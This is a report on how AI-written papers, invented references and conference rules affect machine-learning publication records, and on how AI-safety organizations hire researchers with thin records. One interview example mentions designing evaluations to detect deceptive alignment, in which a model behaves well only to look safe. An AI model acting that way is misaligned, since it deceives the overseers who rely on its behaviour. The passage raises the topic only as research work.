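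He is right about the growth. NeurIPS had 21,575 main-track submissions in 2025, so even 113 extra papers would have made little difference. But the papers often had to meet only a workshop's standard. Algoverse (2025) announced in October that NeurIPS had accepted 60 papers by 230 of its students, up from 7 the year before. The announcement lists the papers by workshop, and several appear under two. It calls NeurIPS the most prestigious conference in the field and says that the previous year's authors went on to Stanford, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon.

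Whether or not these students used AI, this shows that a workshop paper can benefit from the main conference's reputation. The students may well have learned a lot, and a workshop is a sensible place for a first project. But an admissions reader would have to check which track accepted the paper and ask what the applicant did.

### Invented references in accepted papers

The clearest evidence of careless AI use in main-track papers is in their references. Language models sometimes invent a plausible title or add authors to a real paper, and readers can catch these errors without understanding the research.

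Shmatko, Adam and colleagues checked 4,841 papers for GPTZero, a company that sells detection software, and found at least 100 invented references (*GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*). According to Goldman (2026), the references appeared in at least 53 papers, or 1.1% of the total, and a GPTZero employee had checked each reference by hand (*NeurIPS, one of the world's top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*). The company thought AI had probably written or contributed heavily to about half of these papers.

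A later study, *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026), found many more. It counted only references that cited nonexistent works or had badly wrong author lists, and ignored ordinary mistakes such as a wrong year. About one in twenty NeurIPS 2025 papers had at least two references that were probably invented. Some award-winning papers had them too. Its figure includes likely cases as well as confirmed ones, which may explain part of the difference from the earlier study.

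Other venues have the same problem. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found nearly 300 papers with invented references at three language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025. Half were from EMNLP 2025, the most recent of the conferences. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) estimates that papers posted on arXiv in August 2025 contained 3,353 invented references. Most affected papers had only a few, so the problem isn't confined to a small group of fraudulent authors. Papers that showed more signs of AI writing tended to have more invented references.

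An invented reference shows that nobody, including the reviewers, checked the bibliography properly. It doesn't prove that the paper's results are wrong. The NeurIPS board told Goldman that authors might have given a model a partial description of a real paper and asked it to format the reference. An employer who assumes that authors have read everything they cite will sometimes be mistaken.

Checking references cost about four cents a paper in one of Russinovich and colleagues' scans. At that rate, checking every main-track submission to NeurIPS 2025 would have cost less than $900. According to *HALLMARK* (2026), ICLR used an automatic checker in 2026 and rejected papers confirmed to contain invented references, but it also reported a significant rate of false alarms, so someone has to examine the flagged references by hand. As these checks spread, invented references will become a poorer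 guide to how much AI people use, because careful users will remove them before submitting.

### Papers that AI writes

AI can now do much more than polish the text. Zhong (2026) notes in *Want Better ML Reviews?* that an AI system produced a paper good enough for the main track of ACL 2025, a leading language-processing conference. Jiang describes systems that generate whole manuscripts, including the code, figures and data analysis. Pal and Park used Claude Opus 5.5 to help write their code and check their mathematics, and two other models to help review and revise their paper.

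An employer sees the same entry on a publication record however the author used AI. An author who asked AI to check a proof they understand may be more productive and no less skilled, while one who submitted a paper they couldn't explain has shown only that they can operate the system.

It is harder to say how much AI has increased output. *How AI slop is causing a crisis in computer science* cites a study in *Science* which found that adopting language models raised researchers' productivity by as much as 89.3%. At the top of that range, someone who used to write three papers would write between five and six. Spence's condition depends on whether strong or ordinary researchers gained more, which paper counts alone don't show.

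Reviewers use AI too. According to Zhong, hidden watermarks showed that AI had written about 1% of all reviews at ICML 2026 despite a rule against it. The true share was probably higher, since some reviewers will have avoided detection. ICML also allowed reviewers to use AI on papers whose authors agreed, so this figure doesn't measure all AI use in reviewing.

### What conferences have done about volume

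One of ICML's new rules for 2026 is aimed at "thinly sliced contributions", meaning many papers with small variations on one theme (program chairs Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, in *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*). ICML now treats all of an author's submissions as prior work. If two are on related topics, each has to cite the other and discuss it in the main text, and reviewers receive anonymous copies of both.

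An author who breaks this rule, or submits low-quality AI-generated work, can have all their papers rejected without review, including those with other co-authors. A senior researcher can have papers rejected because of something a student did without their knowledge, so group leaders have a reason to read everything that carries their name.

ICML also requires authors to nominate a qualified reviewer with each paper, and anyone with four or more submissions must help to review or organize the conference. In 2025, NeurIPS allowed its chairs to withhold reviews from authors who were late with their own reviewing, and to reject the papers of grossly negligent reviewers.

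In 2026, the NeurIPS position paper track required authors to write most of the text themselves and use AI only for copy-editing and similar changes. Its chairs thought heavy AI use in this kind of writing had little benefit for other researchers.

Other venues limit the number of papers directly. ICLR's cap for 2027 is 20 submissions per author, which Zhong's figures suggest affects very few people. At ICLR 2025, the author with the most submissions had 42, the 25th had 21 and the 50th had 17. A cap of 20 would therefore have affected fewer than 50 people. No one was first author on more than seven submissions.

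Zhong suspects that teams would respond to a strict cap by dropping minor co-authors and submitting the paper anyway. This would not reduce the load on overworked reviewers, but it would help employers, because fewer people would have papers on their record that they had contributed little to.

*Transactions on Machine Learning Research* gives each author an annual submission budget. An author can submit two papers a year if all are single-author, or nine if all have nine authors. Adding someone to a paper as a favour now uses up part of that person's budget. In October 2026, arXiv began limiting each person to two submissions a month, according to Pal and Park.

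A submission fee would cost ordinary researchers more per accepted paper than strong ones, because weaker papers need more attempts. Suppose each submission costs $100, and a strong researcher's papers have a 35% chance of acceptance while an ordinary researcher's have a 25% chance. The strong researcher would pay an average of $286 per accepted paper, and the ordinary one $400. The fee would widen the cost gap that Spence's condition depends on, but it would also burden a student without funding much more than a company.

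There is little evidence that any of these rules reduce volume. ICML's submissions more than doubled in 2026 despite the rule on thin slicing, and ICLR's more than doubled for 2027 despite its cap. Growth might have been even faster without the rules.

Some conferences now reject papers whose authors review badly. CVPR, a computer vision conference, rejected 19 papers for this reason in 2025 that it would otherwise have accepted. ICML rejected about 2% of submissions in 2026 because authors serving as reviewers had broken its rules on AI. Zhong argues that rejection is too severe a penalty for ordinary poor reviewing and proposes a points system instead, which no conference has yet tested. Reviewers might earn one point for a standard review and spend five to skip an assignment or 100 on free conference registration.

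### Whether employers have changed what they look at

So far there are more proposals than changes. Pal and Park report that a working group in theoretical computer science recommended considering at most three works per applicant and asking candidates to give chalk talks, in which they explain technical ideas at a board. A meeting of mathematicians recommended giving less weight to the text of a PhD thesis and more to its oral defence. In Pal and Park's model, limiting the number of papers reduces the reward for volume, and a good oral examination makes people who understand their field easier to identify.

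Some industry labs already rely on other evidence. OpenAI uses competition results, and many alignment organizations set work tests. But labs had reasons to do this before papers became easy to produce, and some DeepMind teams still ask for a strong publication record. Goldman describes NeurIPS as a "prime hunting ground" for AI labs, where a good showing can lead directly to job offers.

Miserocchi and colleagues compared accepted and rejected ICLR authors and found that acceptance helped people move to large technology firms. Researchers could test whether employers have adjusted by repeating the comparison with authors from 2025 or 2026. A much smaller effect would suggest that these firms now give less weight to an acceptance, though a weaker job market could also reduce the effect.

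Wang suggests checking recommendation letters for PhD applicants. If professors have changed what they value, their letters should now mention coding skill less often and original ideas more often. Wang also warns that this change could favour students from elite universities, who may get more practice at developing and defending ideas. A student elsewhere can learn to code from an AI tutor, but may find it harder to get a professor to spend an hour a week arguing about research.

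## What does a thin record cost a researcher?

A missing paper harms a researcher most when it leaves them just short of what an employer requires. Researchers who can keep working for another year often make up the shortfall and lose little except time, but those whose funding or visa runs out first may have to leave research. Most of the good evidence on how careers recover from setbacks comes from biology and medicine, so it applies only partly to machine learning.

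### How a threshold magnifies one failure

Suppose a PhD student has time for three one-year projects. The labs she wants to join hire anyone with at least two main-track papers and nobody with fewer. An ordinary project has a 70% chance of producing a paper, independent of the others. If she does three ordinary projects, she has a 78% chance of getting at least two papers.

She then considers replacing one of them with a more ambitious project that has only a 20% chance of working. She would still reach two papers if both ordinary projects succeeded (49%), or if only one did and the ambitious project worked too (8%). Her chance of getting a job would fall to 57%.

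The change lowers her expected number of papers from 2.1 to 1.6. The effect on her prospects depends on how many papers the labs require.

| Papers required | Three ordinary projects | Two ordinary and one ambitious |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 93% |
| 2 | 78% | 57% |
| 3 | 34% | 10% |

If the labs want one paper, taking the risk barely lowers her chance of having enough. But if they want three, every project has to succeed, so a single long shot removes most of that chance.

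With a threshold of two, her chance of a job also depends heavily on how the ambitious project turns out. It is 91% if the project works and 49% if it fails, although she is the same researcher and made the same choice in both cases.

Labs could reduce the loss by giving more weight to one outstanding paper. Suppose the ambitious project produces such a paper whenever it works. If labs waived the two-paper rule for anyone with an outstanding paper, her chance would rise only from 57% to 59%, because she usually has a second paper anyway when the ambitious project works.

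Getting a better job when the ambitious project succeeds would make more difference. If an ordinary job is worth 100 to a researcher, three ordinary projects are worth 78 on average. The plan with the ambitious project is worth 69 if an outstanding paper leads to a job worth 150, and 79 if that job is worth 200, slightly more than the three ordinary projects.

### Scientists who narrowly missed a grant

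To measure how a setback affects a career, researchers need to compare people who were about equally good beforehand. *Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) does this with junior scientists who applied between 1990 and 2005 for the main research grant of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), worth $1.3 million over five years on average. It compares 623 people who scored just below the funding line with 561 who scored just above it. The two groups didn't differ significantly on any of 11 characteristics, including their earlier papers and citations.

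A near miss raised the chance that a person would stop applying for NIH grants over the next ten years by 12.6 percentage points, or about one extra person in eight. Some of these people may have continued in science with other funding, so the study doesn't show how many left science.

The people who stayed published about as many papers as the narrow winners, and in the first five years 16.1% of their papers were among the top 5% most cited in their field, compared with 13.3% for the winners. They did this with an average of $290,000 less NIH funding.

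Wang and colleagues tested whether the near-miss group looked better only because its weaker members had left. They removed winners with few highly cited papers until the same share of each group remained. The near-miss group still did better, so they conclude that the setback itself probably improved people's work. The evidence is not overwhelming, because in the analysis that deals best with hidden differences between the groups, a result this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time.

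Scoring just below the funding cutoff also seems to be a poor indicator of a project's quality. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (2026) describes how a US stimulus law briefly let one NIH institute fund 165 grants it would otherwise have rejected, alongside 458 that met the usual standard. The two groups did not clearly differ in citation impact per million dollars, though this doesn't prove they were equally good.

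A rejected conference paper is a much smaller setback than a lost five-year grant, because another deadline is only months away. But the NIH applicants were established enough to lead their own projects, while someone applying for a first research job may have no position from which to try again. Leaving academia isn't always a loss for the researcher, though, because machine learning jobs elsewhere can pay well.

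### When another team publishes first

A successful project can lose some of its value when a rival publishes the same result first, which researchers call getting scooped. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, measured this loss in structural biology, where scientists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Journals make authors upload each structure to a public database, which hides it until about the time the paper appears. Hill and Stein could therefore identify 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017 in which two or more teams had finished the same structure without seeing each other's work.

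Losing a race did some harm, but scooped projects were only 2.6% less likely to be published. They received 21% fewer citations than the winners, which was still 44% of the two papers' combined total.

Five years after being scooped, scientists were about 6% less likely to be adding structures to the database and 2% less likely to be publishing in the life sciences at all. Their later work received 20% fewer citations overall, with a larger drop for novices (34%) than for veterans (16%).

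Scientists also overestimate the danger of being scooped. Hill and Stein surveyed 822 authors, who on average estimated a 27% chance of being scooped between submission and publication. The true figure was about 3%. They expected that being scooped would lose them 59% of their citations. Researchers with these fears may avoid slow projects that are safer than they think.

In machine learning, a rival's preprint often appears while other teams are still working on their own papers. Most structural biologists rarely or never post preprints, but Hill and Stein studied some teams in that field that were still working when a rival published. These teams took 1.4 years longer to complete their projects than teams scooped at the last moment, partly because they added new analysis. Machine learning researchers who responded this way would miss several conference deadlines.

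Each protein also has one right structure, so two papers on the same protein can be close substitutes. Two machine learning papers on the same question will usually differ more, so the second could still add something new. Hill and Stein extend their conclusions only to similar life sciences.

### Novel papers and slow recognition

Ambitious work can also be recognized too late to help its author find a job. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017), in *Bias against Novelty in Science*, studied about 660,000 research articles from 2001 in all fields. They classed an article as novel if its references included a pair of journals that no earlier article had cited together, and they gave more weight to pairs that had little in common. Only 11% of articles had such a pair, and those with novelty scores in the top 1% of their field counted as highly novel.

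One of their examples is a 2004 paper on imaging brain tissue by shaving off thin slices inside an electron microscope. It cited a materials science journal alongside journals in neuroscience and cell biology, a combination nobody had made before. The paper didn't join the top 1% most cited in biology until 2012.

Over 15 years, highly novel papers had 57% higher odds of reaching the top 1% by citations than comparable papers with no new combinations. They also had 15% higher odds of being in the least cited tenth instead of in the middle. But for about the first two years after publication, they were less likely than other papers to be in the top 1%, and they pulled ahead only from the fourth year. They appeared in journals whose recent articles had fewer citations than expected.

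A student who publishes a highly novel paper near the end of a PhD will therefore probably look for a job before its citations reflect its quality. The readers who value it may also work outside the field that hiring committees come from. Highly novel papers had 95% higher odds of being heavily cited by other fields, but no significant advantage in their own.

The results include computer science, but the measure relies on journals, so it poorly fits a field that publishes mainly at conferences. Citations in machine learning may also build up faster, which would shorten the delay.

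### Funding that tolerates early failure

In 1980, NIH reviewers advised the geneticist Mario Capecchi to drop one of the three projects in his grant application because they thought it would never work. He put almost all his effort into it anyway, and shared a Nobel Prize for the result in 2007. He later wrote that if he hadn't had strong data in time, his NIH funding would have ended abruptly. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso tell this story in *Incentives and Creativity* (2009), but suspect that most scientists would have behaved differently. They looked for evidence that funding rules influence the risks scientists take.

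They studied the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private organization that encourages its biologists to take risks. It typically appoints people for five years and renews their appointments at least once. The first review is lenient, and anyone who fails a review gets two more years of funding while they look for other support. NIH grants usually ran for three to five years, paid for specific projects and were hard to renew after a failure.

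Azoulay and colleagues compared 73 scientists appointed by Hughes between 1993 and 1995 with winners of early-career prizes who still needed NIH grants, giving more weight to the prize winners who most resembled the Hughes group. Hughes scientists published 39% more papers and 96% more papers in the top 1% by citations. They also published 35% more papers that did worse than anything they had written before their appointment. One would expect more successes and more failures from people taking bigger risks. The Hughes scientists' research topics also changed more.

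Hughes scientists also had generous budgets and a prestigious title, so patience may not explain the whole difference. Hughes is patient only with people who have already done well. Its selection panel looks for a high-impact paper written without the candidate's former supervisor, which someone with a thin record is unlikely to have. A machine learning lab could copy the long appointments and lenient first review, but it would still have to decide which newcomers to trust.

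### Lost time, fellowships and visas

The student in the earlier example can recover from a failed project if she has a fourth year. If she does one more ordinary project, her chance of having at least two papers rises from 57% to 82%, slightly above the 78% she would have had after three ordinary projects. The ambitious project then delays her career by a year rather than ending it. That year is still expensive, because OpenAI offers recent graduates $295,000 and somebody has to pay her in the meantime.

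Fellowships can give researchers time to finish work that others can evaluate. MATS, which pairs newcomers to AI safety with experienced mentors, runs a main programme of about ten weeks, followed by a longer extension for some participants. In 2024, 36 people took part in a four-month extension, and many said it was often the only stage at which they produced such work. About three quarters of them published their results in some form, including blog posts and code. Someone who has to take another job after ten weeks may have learned just as much but have no finished work to show an employer.

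A thin record can also make it harder for foreign researchers to work in the US. The US offers a temporary visa, the O-1A, and a route to permanent residence, the EB-1A, to people of "extraordinary ability" in fields such as science. Applicants without a major international prize normally have to meet at least three criteria, from a list of eight for the O-1A and ten for the EB-1A. Both lists include writing scholarly articles.

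Neither route requires papers, because applicants can rely on other criteria, such as a high salary or having judged other people's work. But a published researcher will find several of the criteria easier to meet, since citations help to show that a contribution was important and conferences recruit reviewers from their authors. A well-paid engineer at an AI company might qualify without papers, while an independent researcher living on a small grant has fewer alternatives.

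Between 30% and 50% of the 16 people who answered a survey at the end of the MATS extension mentioned visas or location as a worry. According to MATS, foreign participants can usually spend up to three months in the United States but up to six doing independent research in London, which is one reason many chose London.

### What newcomers to alignment research report

At the end of its summer 2023 programme, MATS found that 75% of participants still saw their publication record as an obstacle to a career in alignment, as did over 60% of the winter 2023–24 cohort. These participants had got in against strong competition and had just done eight to ten weeks of supervised research, so the share among all newcomers could well be higher.

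The surveys show what participants worried about, which may not be why employers rejected them. Rejected applicants rarely learn the reason, and a short list of papers is easy to blame.

In a later survey, in 2025, MATS asked its alumni what they had gained from the programme, and 123 people replied. They most often mentioned better research or technical skills (32), followed closely by a stronger CV (30), then professional connections (24) and a reference from a mentor (21). Successful alumni were probably more likely to reply. The survey also doesn't show whether the obstacle has shrunk, because it asked a different question from the earlier one.

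Publishing wasn't enough to get the jobs people wanted most. MATS followed up with 18 participants five months after the 2024 extension. Most had hoped to join a company building the most advanced models, but MATS found no clear case of any of them doing so. Six were doing independent research and three had no job.

In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in AI safety and concluded that organizations lack senior researchers to supervise junior ones. This is one reason they hire very selectively and turn away promising people. Another paper might move one candidate ahead of another, but it wouldn't increase the small number of places.

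### Who bears the cost

A thin record probably hurts researchers most when nobody on the hiring side knows them. A respected supervisor can explain in a letter that a student spent a year on a hard problem and handled it well, but without such a letter the same year looks unproductive.

Unknown researchers may also get less credit for the work they do publish. In Hill and Stein's data, a well-known lab that beat an obscure one to a result received 65% of the two papers' citations, while an obscure lab that beat a well-known one received only 46%.

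People far from the main research centres have fewer chances to meet a mentor who could vouch for them. In *2/3 Aussie and NZ AI Safety folk often or sometimes feel*, a small survey in Australia and New Zealand, respondents rated a lack of well-paid local jobs and mentorship as bigger barriers than not knowing how much more training they needed. Some MATS participants who worried about location had no research community nearby, for example in India.

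A conceptual researcher's projects can succeed without producing conference papers. If 70% of their projects work out, the same as the student's ordinary ones, but only half of the successful projects get into a top venue, each project has a 35% chance of adding a paper. After three years, the researcher has a 28% chance of having at least two papers, compared with the student's 78%, although both did equally good work. An empirical researcher with few papers can also apply for engineering jobs and prove their skill in a coding test, but someone who mainly writes arguments may not be able to.

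These disadvantages add up for someone who works on conceptual questions, lives far from a research centre and has no well-known referee. No study has measured how many such people give up.

### Does the pressure steer people towards safer questions?

Researchers often say that the need to publish pushes them towards easy, predictable projects. One PhD student in AI told Zhou and colleagues that people used to be able to spend a year on a good problem, but "now we sort of have to look for some low-hanging fruit". The student, one of 15 people interviewed, was talking about the pace of the field and the hype on social media, not about hiring in particular.

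In the threshold example, the student has a reason to avoid the ambitious project only until she has two papers. She could start with two ordinary projects and try the ambitious one in her third year if both succeed. If only one succeeds, she does another ordinary project. Her chance of having two papers is still 78%, and about half the time she can attempt the ambitious project without lowering that chance. A fixed threshold might therefore delay risky work instead of preventing it.

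Real employers rarely say how many papers they require, though, and they usually choose the best of many applicants. A student with two papers can't be sure that a third won't help, so she may never feel free to risk an ambitious project. Some ambitious questions also take longer than a year, and someone who has spent years on quick projects may have little practice with them.

The Hughes results are the best evidence that incentives influence what scientists work on, since scientists with more patient funders changed direction more and had more failures. Wang and colleagues found that NIH applicants who narrowly missed funding and stayed wrote a larger number of highly cited papers afterwards, which gives some reason to doubt that a setback makes people retreat to minor, predictable work. However, a safe project on a popular topic can also attract many citations.

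Neither study covers machine learning. Researchers could extend Miserocchi and colleagues' comparison of accepted and rejected ICLR authors by asking experts to rate how risky each author's next project was. If rejected authors chose safer projects than accepted authors with similar scores, that would suggest the pressure to publish affects what people study. The experts would need to see unfinished and abandoned projects as well as published ones, because the riskiest projects are the least likely to become papers.

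## How do alignment organizations judge candidates for jobs?

Most alignment organizations don't require papers. They prefer to test candidates, give them a trial period, or hear from a trusted contact who has worked with them. This gives people with thin publication records a better chance than a CV screen would, but mainly if they can run experiments or already know somebody in the field.

### Why a trusted reference can outweigh a paper

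In its 23 interviews with employers and funders, MATS heard that supervisors are in short supply. A senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors well, so even an organization with money to spend can't take on many people who need training. According to MATS, this is why organizations look for people who can work almost unsupervised. They want strong evidence before making an offer because a poor hire would use up scarce supervision. MATS reports that the best evidence comes from having worked with the candidate or from a trusted colleague who has. Employers learn more from this than from credentials, interviews "or even publications".

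Employers value a calibrated reference, from someone whose standards they know, much more than an ordinary academic letter. MATS heard that "every professor says their students are brilliant". Suppose two in ten candidates would do well in a job. If a referee praises nine of the ten, including both good ones, a praised candidate has a 22% chance of being good, up from 20% without the reference. If another referee praises only three, including both good ones, the chance is 67%. An employer can tell these referees apart only if it knows how often each gives praise.

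Resolution's hiring plans also fit this account. Researchers from the UK government's AI Security Institute and the research group Timaeus founded the nonprofit in 2026, and it wants 40 to 80 staff within two years. It will receive $52 million of its $160 million grant only if it meets conditions on hiring and computing needs. Even so, it said at its launch that it didn't plan to recruit people who still need substantial mentorship, and acknowledged that this might reduce their opportunities.

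The interviews are weaker evidence than a count of 23 would normally provide. One person conducted and analysed them all, and MATS describes the result as a synthesis of impressions. MATS also runs a fellowship that supplies the kind of reference it found most valuable, and it asks for donations at the end of the post. A separate review, *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, also found a shortage of senior researchers who could mentor juniors, but it draws on about three years of posts from the same field, so it may partly repeat the same claims.

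Organizations hire selectively for reasons besides a shortage of supervisors. An organization with hundreds of applicants for one job would be selective however many supervisors it had. MATS also found that some larger organizations had room for more people but couldn't hire them because of internal headcount limits.

Relying on references favours people who are already in the network. To get a calibrated reference, a newcomer has to work with a well-known researcher, and the field is short of those researchers' time. MATS suggests that mentors give each departing fellow a structured evaluation covering research taste, speed, communication and independence. Employers could then compare fellows more easily, but the evaluations wouldn't help an equally good researcher who never got a fellowship.

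### What the adverts ask for

Google DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment Team works on risks from artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. Its 2026 call for applicants doesn't mention papers, though some other DeepMind teams ask for a strong publication record. The team looks for people who share its concern about these risks, take initiative and work well with others. Some of its jobs don't require research experience.

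Two Berkeley nonprofits also do not list papers among their hiring criteria. Redwood Research's *Careers* page lists communication skills, an interest in AI safety and, for technical jobs, experience with machine learning and software. METR, which measures what AI systems can do and what risks they pose, describes its tests and interviews on its *Careers* page but does not mention publications.

Anthropic treats papers as a bonus. Its *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* advert lists them only among the things that strong candidates "may also" have. The company does expect some experience contributing to empirical AI research, which could include unpublished projects. In its *Researcher, Alignment Science* advert, OpenAI asks for a strong record in technical problem solving, such as programming contests, mathematics competitions or demanding research projects. For a job studying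 misalignment, OpenAI wants a research record but accepts open-source projects or "high‑impact internal work" instead of publications, which helps people whose last employer kept their work private.

Outsiders have a better chance at research jobs like these than at jobs putting safety methods into products. MATS found that AI companies fill the product jobs largely with their existing engineers, who already know the systems.

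The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has different criteria for different teams. In its *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* advert, for a team studying whether people can still monitor advanced models, it accepts "technical publications, blog posts, or other publicly visible contributions". Another 2026 advert, for people to test the safeguards on AI systems, lists peer-reviewed papers at top venues as one example of useful experience.

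At the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small nonprofit that develops mathematical theory for understanding neural networks, a good publication record can spare a candidate a trial period as a visiting researcher. ARC's *Researcher* advert is open to people with no research record, but most of them would start as visiting researchers. ARC expected to offer permanent jobs straight away only to people with a "legible research track-record".

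| Employer | Papers | Tests and trials | Conceptual work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, AGI safety | not among the criteria | interviews only | guides the research, but researchers must be able to code |
| METR | not mentioned | paid take-home tests and a trial of about two days | describes its research as empirical |
| Redwood Research | not mentioned | no details on its careers page | some, alongside experiments |
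| Alignment Research Center | needed to skip the visiting stage | three-hour test, one-day visit, then usually a period as a visitor | yes, mainly mathematical |
| UK AISI | depends on the team | technical assessment and interviews | some, such as analysing risks |
| Anthropic, Alignment Science | a bonus | interviews in the programming language Python | job centres on experiments |
| OpenAI, Alignment Science | not among the criteria | no details in the advert | job centres on experiments |

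Senior candidates may need papers more. BlueDot, which runs introductory courses on AI safety, asked more than ten hiring managers what they needed. It describes a research lead as a recognized expert "with the publications and collaborations to show for it". The profile combines answers from several organizations, so it isn't any one employer's rule. In its advert for a *Research Lead* (2026), FAR.AI, another research nonprofit, calls publications useful but cares more about whether companies and governments change what they do.

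Organizations have reason to ask more of a research lead than of a junior researcher. An afternoon is long enough for a candidate to show that they write good code, but not that they can direct a team for three years.

Even employers who don't ask for papers usually want to see some of a candidate's work. In *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For*, Barnes (2025) reports that leaders of AI safety organizations strongly urged job seekers to make their work public through projects, blog posts and even comments. A candidate with no conference papers but several good technical posts is therefore in a much better position than one whose work nobody can see.

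### Jobs for people who work mainly with arguments

Google DeepMind's safety team says that conceptual arguments about future AI tend to drive its research, because it expects that much of the work on today's systems won't carry over to more dangerous ones. One example is its work on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge which one is right. But candidates need more than good arguments to get hired, because the team's researchers also have to be fairly skilled engineers.

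Redwood Research is open to non-experimental work. Its *Member of Technical Staff* advert describes analysing safety measures "through empirical methods or otherwise", though it also requires machine learning and software skills. 80,000 Hours' *Redwood Research* listing includes a researcher in "Conceptual Reasoning Capabilities", at the same $350,000 to $850,000 as an empirical researcher. A conceptual background should help, but the job title could mislead applicants because the role is to improve AI models. According to MATS's *Caspar Oesterheld*, a profile of a Redwood researcher who has also published on decision theory, the work involves making models better at questions where nobody can check the answer and progress comes from argument.

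For a risk-modelling job, UK AISI asked for experience with threat models, which describe how harm might happen, or safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. The experience could be in AI, cybersecurity or national security.

Resolution is hiring most directly for conceptual work. In September 2026, it advertised a *Research Scientist, Philosophy Program* role, with pay starting at $236,000, to study questions such as what honesty means for an AI model and which moral theories should guide its behaviour. The advert suggests that a good candidate would have a PhD or a record of rigorous research, but it doesn't require applicants to meet every criterion. They must send a cover letter, a CV with links to their publications and the names of two or three referees. They can show their motivation through earlier alignment papers or by explaining why they want to change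 fields. Although some projects are mainly conceptual, a philosopher with no publications would probably struggle to pass the first screen.

MATS uses "Connectors" for people who create new research directions and "Iterators" for people who quickly run experiments within an existing direction. Such openings are rare partly because most alignment organizations start with one Connector who has an agenda, and then hire Iterators to carry it out. MATS's 2024 *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* also ranked Iterators as the top need for the safety teams at leading AI companies and for small technical organizations.

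### One application, step by step

Suppose a researcher with no papers applies to Google DeepMind's safety team after spending a year on a project that failed. She can send a note with her CV, using one paragraph to explain why she would be good at the job and another to explain why she wants it. The team asks for blunt language and promises that a real person will read the note. An empty publication record probably hurts her most at this stage, but the note lets her explain what she did that year.

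Candidates who pass the previous stage have a short interview, which the team designed so that practice wouldn't help much. A fairly small number go on to about four remote interviews on different topics. Candidates can use AI coding agents as much as they like in the engineering interviews, and the team expects most people who choose not to use them to fail. A very small number of candidates then have interviews to match them with a particular team. The process usually takes at least two months.

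Yong and Joseph, a machine learning researcher and a research manager at the nonprofit Constellation, describe the kinds of questions candidates for AI safety jobs should expect. They write about the field in general and warn that interviews differ a lot, even between teams at one organization.

In a research brainstorm, the interviewer might ask how the candidate would design an evaluation to detect deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well only to appear safe. There may be no correct answer. A strong candidate explains how they understand the question, works out what they would need to know, proposes a first step and admits what they are unsure about. Candidates who just recite the right concepts do poorly. The interviewer learns how someone approaches an unsolved problem, which a finished paper rarely shows.

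Interviewers test research taste by asking which alignment problems people neglect, or what the candidate would work on in the job. They then push back, and a good candidate changes their mind when the objection is sound and defends their view when it isn't. Yong and Joseph add that the team may also be checking whether a candidate's interests match its own. If so, someone who thinks the team's whole approach is mistaken may do badly, even if they are right.

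Another common request is "Walk me through your project and what you'd do differently in retrospect." The applicant's failed project could serve her as well as a published one. She might explain which assumption was wrong and what experiment would have exposed it in a month. Behavioural interviews test whether candidates explain themselves clearly and can take criticism without giving in or becoming defensive.

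### Work tests and paid trials

A work test lets an employer judge a person's work without relying on anyone else's opinion of it. Candidates all do a similar task, and the person marking it doesn't need to know who has published. METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Research* advert says the organization evaluates candidates mainly through work tests.

A work test helps people with thin records most when it comes early, because an employer that first rejects everyone without papers never sees how they would have done on it. In Timaeus' *Research Scientist* process, successful applicants did a paid four-hour assessment before they spoke to anyone. In 2025, METR's *Open Roles* page invited people to try a paid task that could lead to a full-time job for anyone who did especially well.

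Paid trials let employers watch candidates work for longer than interviews do. FAR.AI's advert for a *Research Scientist* in April 2026 described a 72-minute programming test, a short call, two interviews and a trial of one to two weeks. By August, its advert for the role limited the trial to one week. At the Alignment Research Center, most staff start as visiting researchers, typically for ten weeks.

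These methods can take a lot of money and time. Suppose an employer pays 100 candidates $50 an hour to take a four-hour test, and a researcher spends half an hour marking each one. The employer spends $20,000 and uses 50 hours of the researcher's time, while the candidates spend 400 hours competing for one job. Alignment Research Center expected about half of its visiting researchers to stay. At ten weeks a visit, that means about 20 weeks of visits per permanent hire, although the visitors do research during them.

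Work trials reduce the advantage of having a famous supervisor, but they favor people with free time. Candidates with jobs or young children may be unable to do even a one-week trial, and METR warns that visa rules can prevent it from paying people.

Employers disagree about how long a trial should last. Some told MATS that four-week trials would let them assess four to five times as many people, though less research would get done. Others thought that even three-month fellowship projects were often too short to tell independent researchers from people who do well only under close supervision. Four weeks is probably enough to see whether someone writes good code and gets on with the team, but seeing how they choose a new question after their first idea fails could take much longer.

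### How well selection methods predict performance

Psychologists have measured how well common hiring methods predict performance, mostly in jobs outside research. Schmidt and Hunter (1998) summarized 85 years of studies in *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology*. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) revised many of the estimates in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*. The table gives the correlation between each method's results and later job performance.

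| Method | 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Work sample test | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| Trial period in the job | 0.44 | – |
| Reference check | 0.26 | – |

Employers only see how the people they hire perform, so researchers adjust the correlations between hiring measures and job performance to account for applicants who weren't hired. Sackett and colleagues argued that earlier studies had often adjusted too much.

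On the newer figures, a work test is useful but far from decisive. If test scores and job performance both follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.33 means that the higher scorer of two random candidates would do the job better about 61% of the time. For a structured interview, in which every candidate gets the same questions and interviewers mark the answers against a set scale, the figure is about 64%. Alignment organizations could probably improve their brainstorms with little effort by asking every candidate the same questions and agreeing in advance on what a good answer contains.

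Alignment employers trust references most, but references were the weakest predictor of job performance in the 1998 estimates. The studies behind those estimates mostly covered ordinary references. A calibrated reference should be more informative, especially from someone who has worked with the candidate for months, but MATS offers no data on how well people hired through such references performed.

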